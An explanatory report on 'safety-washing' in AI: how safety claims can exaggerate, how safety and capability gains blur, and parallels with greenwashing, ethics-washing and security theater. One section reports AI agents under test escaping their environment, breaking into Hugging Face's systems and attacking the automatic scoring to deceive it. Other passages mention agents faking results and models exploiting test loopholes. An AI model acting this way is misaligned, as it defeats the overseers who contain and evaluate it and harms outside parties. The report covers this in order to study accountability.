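# Safety-washing in AI research and industry

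## AI safety, capabilities and what outsiders can see

Safety-washing is the practice of signalling that research, a product or a company reduces the risks of artificial intelligence by more than it does. The word is modelled on "greenwashing", a similar charge against companies' environmental claims. To judge such a charge, readers need to know what "safety" can mean in AI and who holds the evidence for it.

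The systems at issue are mostly general-purpose AI models, which learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of tasks, from summarising a legal document to writing computer code. An AI agent is such a model set up to act with little human oversight, for example by running programs or using websites. A system's capabilities are its general abilities, such as reasoning, recalling knowledge and coding. Developers usually measure them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks.

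Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals and respect the limits that its developers and users intend. A model's ability to write a computer virus is a capability. Whether it writes one for a stranger who asks depends partly on its alignment and partly on the filters and monitoring around it. Alignment is difficult because developers cannot write their intentions directly into the program. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, gives the example of a developer who wants a product that gives accurate and helpful answers but trains the model to predict the next word in a text, which only partly overlaps with that aim.

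### Three meanings of "safety"

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad definition, under which the field includes any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They expect many safety researchers would agree if asked, but they also show that researchers and organisations often talk as if the field were mainly about catastrophes from future systems. This marginalises work on biased algorithms, privacy or misinformation. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) instead defines safety as the avoidance of unintended harm, but notes that influential international reports use the word for the full range of risks from advanced AI.

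Three meanings of "safety" matter most when reading a company's claims. Safety can mean preventing catastrophe, including one in which AI systems escape human control with no clear way to regain it. It can mean preventing misuse, such as the deliberate use of a system for fraud, a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. Or it can mean preventing everyday harm to users, such as invented facts, bad medical advice or an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot. These categories overlap, since a biological attack planned with a model's help would be both misuse and catastrophe, but they require quite different work. A company that has cut its chatbot's rate of bad medical advice has made the product safer for its users. But that result is no evidence about whether the same model could help someone make a pathogen, let alone whether the company could stop a more capable successor from acting against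 instructions.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's wide definition is useful for organising research, because researchers can justify each project by the harm it prevents. But under such a wide definition, customers and legislators learn very little from the word "safety" alone. Anyone who claims that a model is "safer" needs to specify which harm it is safer against and what it is being compared with.

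### Why safety and capability are hard to separate

Safety gains are harder to distinguish from capability gains in AI than in most software. Making an ordinary database twice as fast doesn't close its security holes, and nobody mistakes a security fix for a gain in speed. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use this contrast to explain the problem in AI, noting that if speed and security were as entangled in computing as capability and safety are in AI, engineers could present mere speed-ups as security research.

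Safety and capability are entangled for several reasons. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, so it causes fewer accidents. Training a model on human preferences can steer it away from hazardous behaviour, but people also prefer clever assistants, so the same training rewards competence. However, a more capable model can also do more damage when someone uses it to cause harm. Progress in capability therefore makes a system safer in some respects and more dangerous in others, often in the same release. Ren and colleagues found that scores on many common safety benchmarks largely rise with general capability.

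Differential safety progress is the improvement in safety that comes from safety work itself, beyond what more capable models would have brought anyway. Suppose a chatbot gives false answers to 20 out of 100 medical questions. A year later, the company trains a larger model with no special safety work, and the number drops to 12. A safety team then trains this model to admit when it does not know, and the number drops to 9. The company can truthfully announce that false answers have fallen by more than half, but the larger model accounts for 8 of the 11 fewer errors, and only the remaining 3 are differential safety progress.

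With misuse, a new model can be more dangerous than the one it replaces even after good safety work. Suppose the old model gave a would-be attacker useful help in 5 attempts out of 100, and the new one, without fresh safeguards, would give it in 30. A filter that cuts the 30 to 10 is a substantial piece of safety work, but the new model still helps attackers twice as often as the old one did. Looking only at the filter would make the release seem safer than it is, while comparing only the totals would make it seem that the safety team achieved nothing.

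There are real cases of differential progress. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which developers kept models from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats by filtering the training data. Simply making a model larger would not have had this effect. Ren and colleagues point to methods that made models markedly more robust without necessarily raising their general capabilities. In each case, though, measuring the effect requires comparing the model with how it would have behaved without the safety work. For a commercial model, usually only the company that trained it can make that comparison.

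### The developers and the documents they publish

Few companies are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Bengio and colleagues also include Chinese models such as DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 in their examples of language systems. The group is small because developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. These costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

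These companies tell the public about safety mostly through two kinds of document. One is the system card, published with a new model, in which the developer reports its tests, the risks it found and the safeguards it applied. A typical card gives test results for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or hacking, and shows how often the model refuses harmful requests and how easily users can talk it out of refusing. It also describes any testing by outside groups. The developer decides which tests to run and how much of the results to publish.

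A safety framework sets out how a developer will test its models and what it will do if a model reaches a specified danger threshold. The rules often have an if-then form. For example, if tests show that a model could give a novice real help towards a biological weapon, the company must put certain protections in place before release. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. Most of these commitments are voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of the practices legal requirements.

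There is evidence that companies act on worrying results. In 2025, several added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. However, Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on the long-term effect of voluntary measures as limited.

### The information gap

A developer knows what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during training and how the model did on internal tests. It also has records of who raised concerns, who overruled them and why. Outsiders can use the released product and read what the company chooses to publish. They normally cannot see the test logs, and they may not know that the company has a more capable model, since leading developers often use systems internally that are more advanced than any on sale. Training also costs too much for outsiders to repeat the work, which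 is how scientists usually check each other's results.

Companies can have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets or withholding details that would make a model easier to attack. But Bengio and colleagues note that not disclosing training data can also hide problematic practices, such as the use of unlicensed material. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these reasons explains a company's secrecy.

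A second problem, which affects developers as well, is that tests before release often fail to predict how a model will behave in use. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use or exploit loopholes in the tests. In one experiment reviewed by Bengio and colleagues, language models tuned to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores nevertheless stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. A company could report such scores in good faith and still mislead its readers. A safety claim that turns out to be false is therefore weak evidence of bad faith by itself, and it would help to know what the company had in its files when it made the claim.

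Outside scrutiny has improved somewhat. Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and study, and several jurisdictions have introduced rules on transparency and incident reporting. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency, tests models that companies submit voluntarily. But there are no universal standards for testing AI systems, as Andrew Strait, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. Evaluators also mostly depend on the access that developers agree to give them.

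### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026 these questions moved from specialist debate into national politics. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs an online repository of AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, dates the attack's peak to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. After an internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

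In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the incident unprecedented and said its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. The later chronology does not contradict this but adds that the discovery came about a week after the breach and after the victim had gone public. OpenAI's full technical report, published on 26 August, conceded that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said more bluntly that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

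The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. They ran without the safeguards on OpenAI's public products because the test was supposed to measure their full ability. A system card describes a model at release, so a reader of every OpenAI card would have learned little about the prototype or how well the company could contain it.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' written-out reasoning, and limited the inquiry to the events of 7–13 July. OpenAI had said publicly in July that the models broke in to obtain the solutions to the test. The outside investigators concluded that the agents could already produce answers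 and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so they could deceive it. They also found that about 700 agents had taken part.

People still disagree about how complete the record is. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who leads a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI on 9 September that it had "redacted many important details", according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. He asked 16 questions and requested answers by 1 October. The two positions are compatible because the investigators were vouching for their own report on a single week, while Hawley was also asking about the company's policies and other incidents.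 Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information so they could assess its models themselves. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed account, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with the power to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which leading developers' agents faked results, escaped from a test environment or went against what their users wanted.

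By late September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were warning of the dangers of their technology and calling for independent testing. Some analysts suspected that they had investors and possible legislation in mind. The companies pointed to their conduct. An Anthropic spokesperson said the firm had asked for regulation for several years, and an OpenAI spokesperson said it had paused training of its most advanced models. Conrad Stosz, who once led the federal testing agency and now works at the evaluation group Transluce, told the Associated Press that the companies were proposing to set their own auditing terms and choose their own evaluators. He said it was still unclear whether those evaluators would get enough access to investigate thoroughly without losing their independence.

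## What counts as safety-washing

Adam Scholl proposed the word in *Safetywashing*, a short post published on 1 July 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated the dangers of advanced AI. He began with the oil company Chevron, which owns a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California. Chevron spends little on the preserve, he wrote, and many millions on television advertisements about it. He took the spending claim from a book that was plainly hostile to Chevron and warned that it might be misleading, though he had confirmed that the preserve and the advertisements exist. Scholl expected similar greenwashing in AI alignment because the field was attracting more money and attention every year, which would give more people a reason to make their projects look "more alignment-friendly than they are".

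Scholl may not have been the first to use the word. He had searched for it before posting and found little, but one reader replied that people in AI ethics were already using it in 2018, mostly on Twitter. Six months after Scholl's post, Lizka Vaintrob published a similar one on a forum for the effective altruism movement. She noticed his only after drafting hers. The word caught on quickly, at least among people close to the subject. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in a later review that he had used it at least every week or two over the past year.

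### Three definitions

Scholl does not make dishonesty a condition of safety-washing. He thinks the most typical greenwashing involves deception, but he also discusses the signs hotels use to ask guests to reuse their towels. He guesses that these do a little good overall, and he is sure that some come from "people who earnestly care". His AI example is a company that called its plan the safest route to general intelligence, though he admits that he had only read its website and might be missing something.

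In *Beware safety-washing*, Vaintrob (2023) defines the practice as misleading people into thinking that products or practices are safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company, when that isn't true. The tactics she lists are all choices, although people can also mislead others by accident. A company might pick whichever approach to safety suits it, or say "safety" when it means something else that the public wants. It might show off a safety team that has little power, or spread the idea that worries about AI are crazy. The harms she describes don't depend on motive. People lose track of which problems matter, go to work for companies they would otherwise avoid, and feel safer than they are. Companies that already have the public's approval also have less reason to improve.

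Ren and colleagues apply the term "safety-washing" mainly to research. They use it when people regard a technique as safety research even though it improves a model's safety no more than its other properties. They write separately that people can exploit the vagueness of "AI safety", "intentionally or not", to present capability gains as safety advances. Part of their explanation involves no lying, since other researchers tend to treat a well-known safety team's publications as safety work by default.

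The same conduct can count as safety-washing under one of these definitions but not another. Suppose a research group reports a better truthfulness score in good faith, but the improvement comes entirely from using a larger model. Ren and colleagues would call this safety-washing. It is less clear whether Vaintrob's definition applies, since nobody set out to mislead anyone. Now suppose a company publishes excellent safety papers and its chief executive tells newspapers that safety comes first, but its safety staff have no say over what it releases. Vaintrob's definition covers this company because it includes false impressions about priorities. Ren and colleagues' definition does not, because there is nothing wrong with the company's techniques.

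### The parts of the charge

An accusation of safety-washing usually combines four claims: someone has signalled that something makes AI safer; it reduces risk less than they signalled; they gain from being believed, perhaps through sales, grants, recruits or lighter regulation; and they know about the shortfall or do not care whether there is one.

Safety-washing requires both the signal and the shortfall. Poor safety work with no signal is not safety-washing, nor is publicity with no shortfall, because the sender has earned it.

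Gain is a weaker element because it is almost always there. Honest developers also profit when people believe them. Leading American developers, for example, are calling for stricter safety rules just as cheaper Chinese models threaten their position. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, said many of the views behind these calls were "very genuinely held", but he also saw a conflict of interest. A researcher who oversells a method out of vanity also misleads readers as much as one who does it for money. Gain is a good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false or that the sender knew it was.

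Knowledge is the hardest part to establish from outside. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz described an exchange between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Calvin had listed conduct that seemed at odds with the company's reputation for caution, including $500 billion in deals for computing power and a revised policy that dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei answered with sacrifices the company had made, such as very aggressive biology filters, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agreed that the sacrifices were substantial. But Amodei himself noted that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each one, and Mowshowitz thought that in several cases other considerations had forced the decision. Both lists can be accurate without showing what the executives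 believed.

Senders can also fool themselves. One of Scholl's readers suggested that safety-washing helps some capabilities researchers live with their doubts about the work. Such a researcher would sincerely deny any intent to deceive. The charge therefore has to cover indifference as well as knowledge, or it would miss people who avoid evidence they would rather not see. Indifference is also easier to document. If the sender never ran an easy, well-known test that would have exposed the problem, outsiders can point to the missing test without having to prove what the sender was thinking.

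### Hard cases

Whether hotel towel signs mislead guests depends almost entirely on what guests take them to mean. Guests are right to conclude that reusing a towel saves water, but they may be quite wrong if they conclude that the hotel has made a serious effort for the environment. Scholl suspects that hotels would care less about water if utilities were cheaper, but that concerns motive and doesn't settle whether anyone was misled. Similarly, the small print under a chatbot that tells users to check important answers probably helps a little, and it becomes a problem only when the company offers it as its main answer to bad medical advice.

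The butterfly preserve is easier to judge, if Scholl's figures are right. The advertisements may be entirely true, and the butterflies do benefit, but viewers who see such advertisements this often will reasonably assume that the company does a great deal for nature. When a company spends far more on publicising a safety measure than on the measure itself, the real benefit can be tiny compared with what the publicity suggests.

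Companies can also mislead by leaving things out. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 99 of 100 dangerous requests, but does not mention a second test in which simple rewording reduced the figure to 60. The published number is true, but because the company had both results and chose to publish one, it very likely knew about the shortfall. The Week's *Companies are increasingly AI washing* quotes the New York State Bar Association on a similar practice, in which firms promote tests on past data where AI beats human analysts and omit real situations where the same models do badly.

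An honest error about whether a method works is not safety-washing. Suppose a team trains a model to refuse questions about weapons, tests it thoroughly and reports that the method works. Six months later, attackers find a phrasing that gets past it. The claim was too strong, but the team had good grounds for it at the time, and calling it safety-washing would punish people for working on hard problems and publishing what they found. The same claim becomes safety-washing if the company learns of the attack and keeps quoting the old result.

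Some sincere work never had much chance of succeeding. Another of Scholl's readers had left a well-paid job to work on AI policy in the European Parliament, with only a strained theory of how this would make AI safer. The reader was horrified to find that most people in the field seemed to be making similar mistakes, and compared such efforts to banning plastic straws to save the climate. Someone else objected that indirect effects are often very large and that policy, unlike straws, is not a small part of the problem. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition depends on what a project *aims* to do, so a project can belong to the field and still achieve nothing. By that definition, ineffective work is wasted effort, and it raises the question of safety-washing only when people make claims for it.

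Researchers disagree more sharply about methods that improve both safety and capability. A training technique might halve a model's false answers and also make it a much better programmer. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would accept it as safety research if its inventors were trying to reduce harm. Ren and colleagues would accept it only if safety had improved disproportionately, and they advise developers not to claim improved safety otherwise. Their rule is stricter than honest reporting requires. The inventors can say that false answers fell by half, that programming improved, and that the model may therefore be better at writing malware. They would mislead readers if they reported only the fall in false answers and let them assume that overall risk had gone down.

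### AI-washing and ordinary exaggeration

AI-washing, unlike safety-washing, means overstating the use of AI. An article on Mondaq, a website that carries lawyers' commentary, defines it as exaggerated, misleading or unsupported claims about AI in a company's marketing, investor communications or reporting. In a typical case, a company adds someone else's model to a minor part of an existing product and calls the product "AI-driven", although it still runs mainly on the old processes. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) treats the practice as strategic deception and so assumes intent, which Scholl does not require. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, brought more than a dozen cases over such claims in 2025, according to Mondaq's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*. The Week notes that people now also use the word for employers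 who blame AI for layoffs that had other causes.

AI-washing and safety-washing can conflict. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* gives the example of a service that a company advertises as fully autonomous although humans remain involved. If those humans catch the system's errors, they are a safeguard, and a company that hides them overstates its AI but understates its safety. A single claim can also exaggerate both. For example, a diagnostic AI sold to a clinic as "99% accurate" may be less capable and riskier than the clinic was promised.

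Inflated safety claims are usually more dangerous than ordinary exaggeration because people who believe them may drop their precautions. A hospital might stop double-checking a chatbot's answers, or a legislator might decide that a law is unnecessary. Someone who believes that a chatbot is the most helpful ever made may just waste a subscription fee. Slogans such as "built with safety in mind" are hard to classify because they promise no particular reduction in risk. But they do suggest something about a company's priorities, which outsiders can sometimes compare with its staffing, its budget and who has the authority to delay a release.

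### The word as a weapon

A commenter on Vaintrob's post agreed that companies would safety-wash, since marketing is always cheaper than the real thing, but thought that safety-washing differed from greenwashing in an important way. Outsiders can check a company's carbon emissions or how it treats its animals, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so it is very hard to say objectively that a company is doing it wrong. The commenter feared that people would use the term to attack anyone who disagreed with them about the best approach.

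Much of its later use fits this prediction. In November 2023 governments and technology companies met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss the risks of the most advanced models. AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), an opinion piece based on the views of the Delft researcher Roel Dobbe, accused the summit of focusing on speculative dangers while documented harms went unchecked. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, said Anthropic had concentrated on future catastrophes at the expense of harm from current systems and had marketed itself with a "veneer of safety". Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained in Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) that talk of existential risk was again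 drawing attention away from present dangers, such as military AI that already helps to kill people.

People who worry mainly about catastrophe make the accusation in the other direction. *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing*, an unfinished draft, accuses the 2025 AI summit in Paris, whose closing statement covered safety in a single paragraph and linked it to trust and economic benefit. One reader responded that the safety community should examine itself first, because so many of its members have personal or financial ties to AI companies.

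These are largely disputes about which harms deserve priority, and accusing the other side of safety-washing adds no evidence. Some critics do make testable claims. AlgoSoc argues, for instance, that training on human feedback makes a model's output more acceptable and reliable, but that more reliable software is not necessarily safer. If a developer offers that training as proof of safety, the objection concerns a real shortfall.

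A more recent accusation relies less on a shared view of AI risk. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit where most of Ren's co-authors worked, published a statement alleging that Anthropic used its reputation for safety to win the confidence of investors, employees and the public while quietly retreating from earlier commitments. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the supporters include both people who want AI development to slow down and people who want it to speed up. They can agree on this accusation because its fairness depends on what Anthropic promised and what it did, which anyone can investigate without first settling how dangerous AI is.

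Vaintrob replied to the original objection that she did not want to hand people another weapon, but she doubted that the right approach to climate change or humane farming was as clear as the commenter implied. She then described different reasons people might work on sexism in AI systems. One person might do it partly to learn how to prevent a later catastrophe. Another might care about reducing sexism for its own sake, which she called very good but different from reducing existential risk. She worried about someone who finds the larger problem too hard, switches to sexism because it is more tractable, and lets the word "safety" hide the switch.

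The commenter answered that Vaintrob had left out researchers who take AI's dangers seriously, including deaths from faulty weapons or medical systems, but find the arguments that AI could cause human extinction flimsy. These researchers work on present and near-future harms and call it AI safety. The commenter held this position and thought it unfair to accuse someone who was making AI safer of safety-washing. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, these researchers are right to call their work AI safety. Vaintrob's reply sorts people by motive, but an outsider can't tell a researcher who rejects extinction arguments from one who is avoiding a hard problem.

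Her other suggestion, which the commenter liked, was to use more specific terms, such as "existential safety". Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, had proposed the same term under Scholl's post. Using specific terms works better because it changes what people claim without addressing their motives. But the meaning of "existential" is disputed too. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* describes a 2023 speech in which Kamala Harris, then US vice president, spoke of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs and asked, "is that not existential for her?" Naming the harm, such as a biological attack or a missed cancer, is safer than naming a category that people can broaden.

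Even a precise name does not show that the work reduces the harm. Dan Hendrycks, later a co-author of the paper by Ren and colleagues, replied to Scholl by recommending that researchers who claim their paper reduces existential risk complete a questionnaire, explaining their reasoning and collecting evidence for it. Another reader expected researchers to treat the questionnaire as a formality. This reader quoted a completed form that argued AI forecasting would help political leaders, and said almost any AI paper could be justified in such general terms. The reader added that these forms might even increase safety-washing by pushing researchers to talk about safety when they had nothing to say. A colleague of Hendrycks replied that a written argument at least stays the same for every audience and gives critics something specific to challenge. The reader could criticize the forecasting argument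 only because someone had written it down, which supports the colleague's point.

Naming the harm and stating the argument answer much of the objection. People can see that a company published one test and withheld another, or that it still quotes a result it knows to be out of date, without knowing how to make AI safe. But these steps don't help when two competent people read the same evidence and disagree about how much a method lowers the risk of catastrophe. In such cases it is premature to call the work safety-washing, and more accurate to say that the researchers disagree.

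### A working definition

In this report, safety-washing means signalling that work, a product or a company reduces AI risk more than it does, when the sender knows this is an exaggeration or has not taken reasonable care to check. The sender need not plan to deceive anyone or profit from the claim. An honest error is not safety-washing if the sender had good evidence for the claim and corrects it when the evidence changes. Reasonable care depends on the sender's resources and the stakes, so a frontier developer has to check more than a doctoral student does. Outsiders can often show that a claim was too strong, but not what the sender knew or checked. Until they can show that, this report calls it an overstated safety claim, which may or may not be safety-washing.

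## Greenwashing, ethics-washing and security theater

Safety-washing is related to greenwashing, which concerns companies' environmental claims; ethics-washing, which concerns technology companies' principles and advisory boards; and security theater, which concerns protection against crime and terrorism. People have documented all three for longer than safety-washing, so there is more evidence about what outsiders can prove and what they can do about it.

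### Greenwashing

The word "greenwashing" began with a hotel towel sign much like the ones Scholl discussed. According to *What Is Greenwashing?*, an explainer from the American environmental group NRDC, Jay Westerveld coined it as a student in a 1986 essay. He had visited a hotel in Fiji that asked guests to reuse their towels for the planet's sake, which also saved the hotel money.

In *The Drivers of Greenwashing*, Delmas and Burbano (2011) define greenwashing as a combination of poor environmental performance and positive communication about it. They sort firms into a grid:

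| | Poor environmental performance | Good environmental performance |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive communication** | Greenwashing firm | Vocal green firm |
| **No communication** | Silent brown firm | Silent green firm |

A firm can start greenwashing in two ways. A polluting firm that used to keep quiet can begin to advertise itself as green, or a clean firm can let its performance slip while its advertisements keep running. Delmas and Burbano concentrate on the first, because a company can change its publicity faster than its environmental performance. The second deserves as much attention in AI, where a developer could earn a reputation for caution with one model and keep that reputation after loosening its rules for the next.

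The misleading claim can concern a whole firm or a single product. General Electric advertised its environmental work in a campaign called "Ecomagination" while lobbying against new clean-air requirements. As with Chevron's butterfly preserve, the advertisements could be accurate and still give a false picture of the company. LG Electronics sold ten refrigerator models with the government-backed Energy Star label although they used too much electricity to qualify.

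Delmas and Burbano also cite a well-known count by TerraChoice, an environmental marketing company that checked products for seven "sins", including vagueness, lack of proof, irrelevance, hidden trade-offs and lying. More than 95 percent of the products it surveyed in 2008 and 2009 had at least one. The figure counts lies together with labels that offered no evidence or used a word like "eco-friendly", so it suggests that careless green claims were very common but doesn't measure how many were false.

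This kind of count could also be done for AI, because a surveyor can record that a claim is vague or unsupported without measuring any damage. Several of the sins have obvious counterparts in AI. For example, a developer commits the sin of the hidden trade-off if it reports that a model gives fewer false answers but not that the model has also become better at writing malware.

For a long time, firms that greenwashed risked little more than criticism. Delmas and Burbano report that the US Federal Trade Commission brought 37 environmental cases between 1990 and 2000, then none until 2009, when it brought five. The European Union has now gone much further with Directive 2024/825, on "empowering consumers for the green transition". According to the trade publication Packaging Europe, member states had to write the directive's blacklist of practices into national law by March 2026, and it applies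 from 27 September 2026.

Ma lists the main prohibitions in *ECGT green claims directive*. Companies may not call a product "green" or "eco-friendly" unless they can show excellent environmental performance or hold a recognised certificate. They may not call it "carbon neutral" based on offsets, which are payments for emission cuts elsewhere, however good the offsets are. A company that promises to reach net zero needs an independently verified plan with measurable, dated milestones. Sustainability labels also need third-party verification, according to the law firm Cooley's guide, *Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition Directive* (2026). Hotel Management Network notes that the rules cover hotels, which Westerveld criticised in his essay forty years earlier.

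It is too early to know whether the directive will reduce greenwashing. A separate EU proposal, the Green Claims Directive, has been withdrawn, according to the certification body C2C Certified (2026).

### Ethics-washing

By 2018 technology companies and governments were producing many ethical principles for AI. Wagner (2018) argued in *Ethics as an escape from regulation* that much of this offered an easy alternative to law. He credited the word "ethics-washing" to Chris Marsden, who had used it at a conference in Cambridge that May.

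Wagner's first example was a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly emphasised how ethically the company behaved, and blamed the British government for a scandal in which the health data of 1.6 million people had been shared without a legal basis. His second example was the European Commission's plan to base AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter is law, but nobody could go to court over a breach of the guidelines. Wagner asked why the Commission did not simply call for technology to respect the rights people already had.

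He did not reject ethics, and he proposed six minimum criteria for taking an ethical initiative seriously:

1. It involves the people affected early and regularly.
2. It allows independent outside oversight, which need not be public.
3. It explains why decisions were taken.
4. It keeps to a stable list of standards and can justify choosing them.
5. It does not put ethics in the place of human rights.
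6. It states how its commitments relate to the law and what happens when they conflict.

These criteria transfer well to AI companies' safety frameworks because an outsider can check most of them without knowing how dangerous a model is.

The most detailed case comes from the expert group that wrote the Commission's guidelines. One member, the University of Mainz philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2019), defined ethics-washing in slides for a European Parliament event as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. Of the group's 52 experts, 23 came from companies and only four were philosophers. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, count 26 industry members, half the group, because they include lobbying associations.

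The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, of the online retailer Zalando, to draft "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out. After several workshops they proposed a list that included autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens and the automatic identification of people by their faces. Industry members then pushed to remove the term "red lines", and neither it nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final text. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC attributed the removal partly to the head of the lobbying association Digitaleurope, who declined to comment.

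This account comes mainly from members who lost the argument, although the published text confirms the result. Industry pressure does not explain everything that was cut. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, such as systems that become intelligent enough to act independently. He thought such scenarios very unlikely but worth including. Two ethicists, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the section stayed, perhaps because they thought it was wrong, and the group reduced it to a footnote.

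In an opinion piece excerpted in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the guidelines lukewarm and deliberately vague, but also the best in the world on the subject. The guidelines did not permanently replace legislation, since the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, which bans social scoring and restricts live facial recognition by police. The claim that they delayed legislation is more plausible. Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 because the guidelines were running late, which gave companies more time without binding rules. However, the delay may not have been deliberate.

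In spring 2019, Google announced an outside council to advise it on AI. Employees publicly demanded the removal of one member, Kay Coles James, who led the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google scrapped the council on 4 April, little more than a week after announcing it. Critics often cite the episode as ethics-washing, though the council ended before anyone could see whether Google would follow its advice. The episode is better evidence that such a body has little independence when the company can abolish it at will.

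Critics also object to "ethics shopping", in which a company picks whichever published principles fit what it already does, or moves its work to a country with lower standards. Others worry about corporate funding. Metzinger included a Facebook-funded ethics institute in Munich among his examples, and *When There's no Fun in Funding*, a Daily Nous guest post by five academics, describes ethics-washing as the co-optation of researchers by commercial interests. Neither funding nor any other kind of gain shows that the research is bad.

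In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, the legal scholar Bietti (2020) warned that criticism of ethics-washing had led to "ethics bashing", which reduces moral philosophy to company boards and codes of conduct and then dismisses it as public relations or ivory-tower talk. She defended ethics as a way of investigating which policies are better, including whether a company should regulate itself at all. Her argument also applies to AI safety. A developer may use a good paper on making models more honest for publicity, but that does not make the paper's findings false. Critics who dismiss all safety research as marketing also lose the expertise they need to recognise a bad safety claim.

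The comparison with ethics-washing is weaker in two respects. First, Metzinger defines ethics-washing as a way to avoid regulation, whereas the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly asked for regulation. Their safety claims could still mislead people or help their companies get the kind of law they prefer. Second, a list of principles doesn't change a product until someone acts on it, whereas much safety research changes how a model behaves, and outsiders with access to the model can test whether it did.

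### Security theater

Bruce Schneier, an American security expert, uses "security theater" for measures designed mainly to make people feel more secure. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) gives the example of a hospital that put electronic bracelets on newborn babies, which set off an alarm if anyone carried a baby through the maternity ward's doors. The United States had about 233 abductions over 22 years, with roughly 4 million births a year. A baby's chance of being abducted was therefore about 1 in 375,000, compared with an infant mortality rate of 1 in 145. Schneier concluded that the hospital used the bracelets mainly to reassure mothers.

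He thought this was reasonable. People sometimes feel less safe than they are, and a cheap measure that calms them can make their sense of safety more accurate. He made the same case for tamper-resistant medicine packaging, which a poisoner can defeat with a syringe, and for the National Guard troops who stood in American airports with unloaded guns after the September 2001 attacks. But he added that politicians and companies usually use security theater to make people feel safer without doing the hard work of protecting them.

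Two years later he gave a stricter definition. Mother Jones' *Security Theater* (2009) quotes him describing measures that do nothing to improve security, such as guards who check photo identification in office lobbies. The bracelets probably don't meet that definition, since the alarm works. Like the bracelets, most disputed AI safeguards do something, and people disagree about whether it is enough to justify the confidence they inspire.

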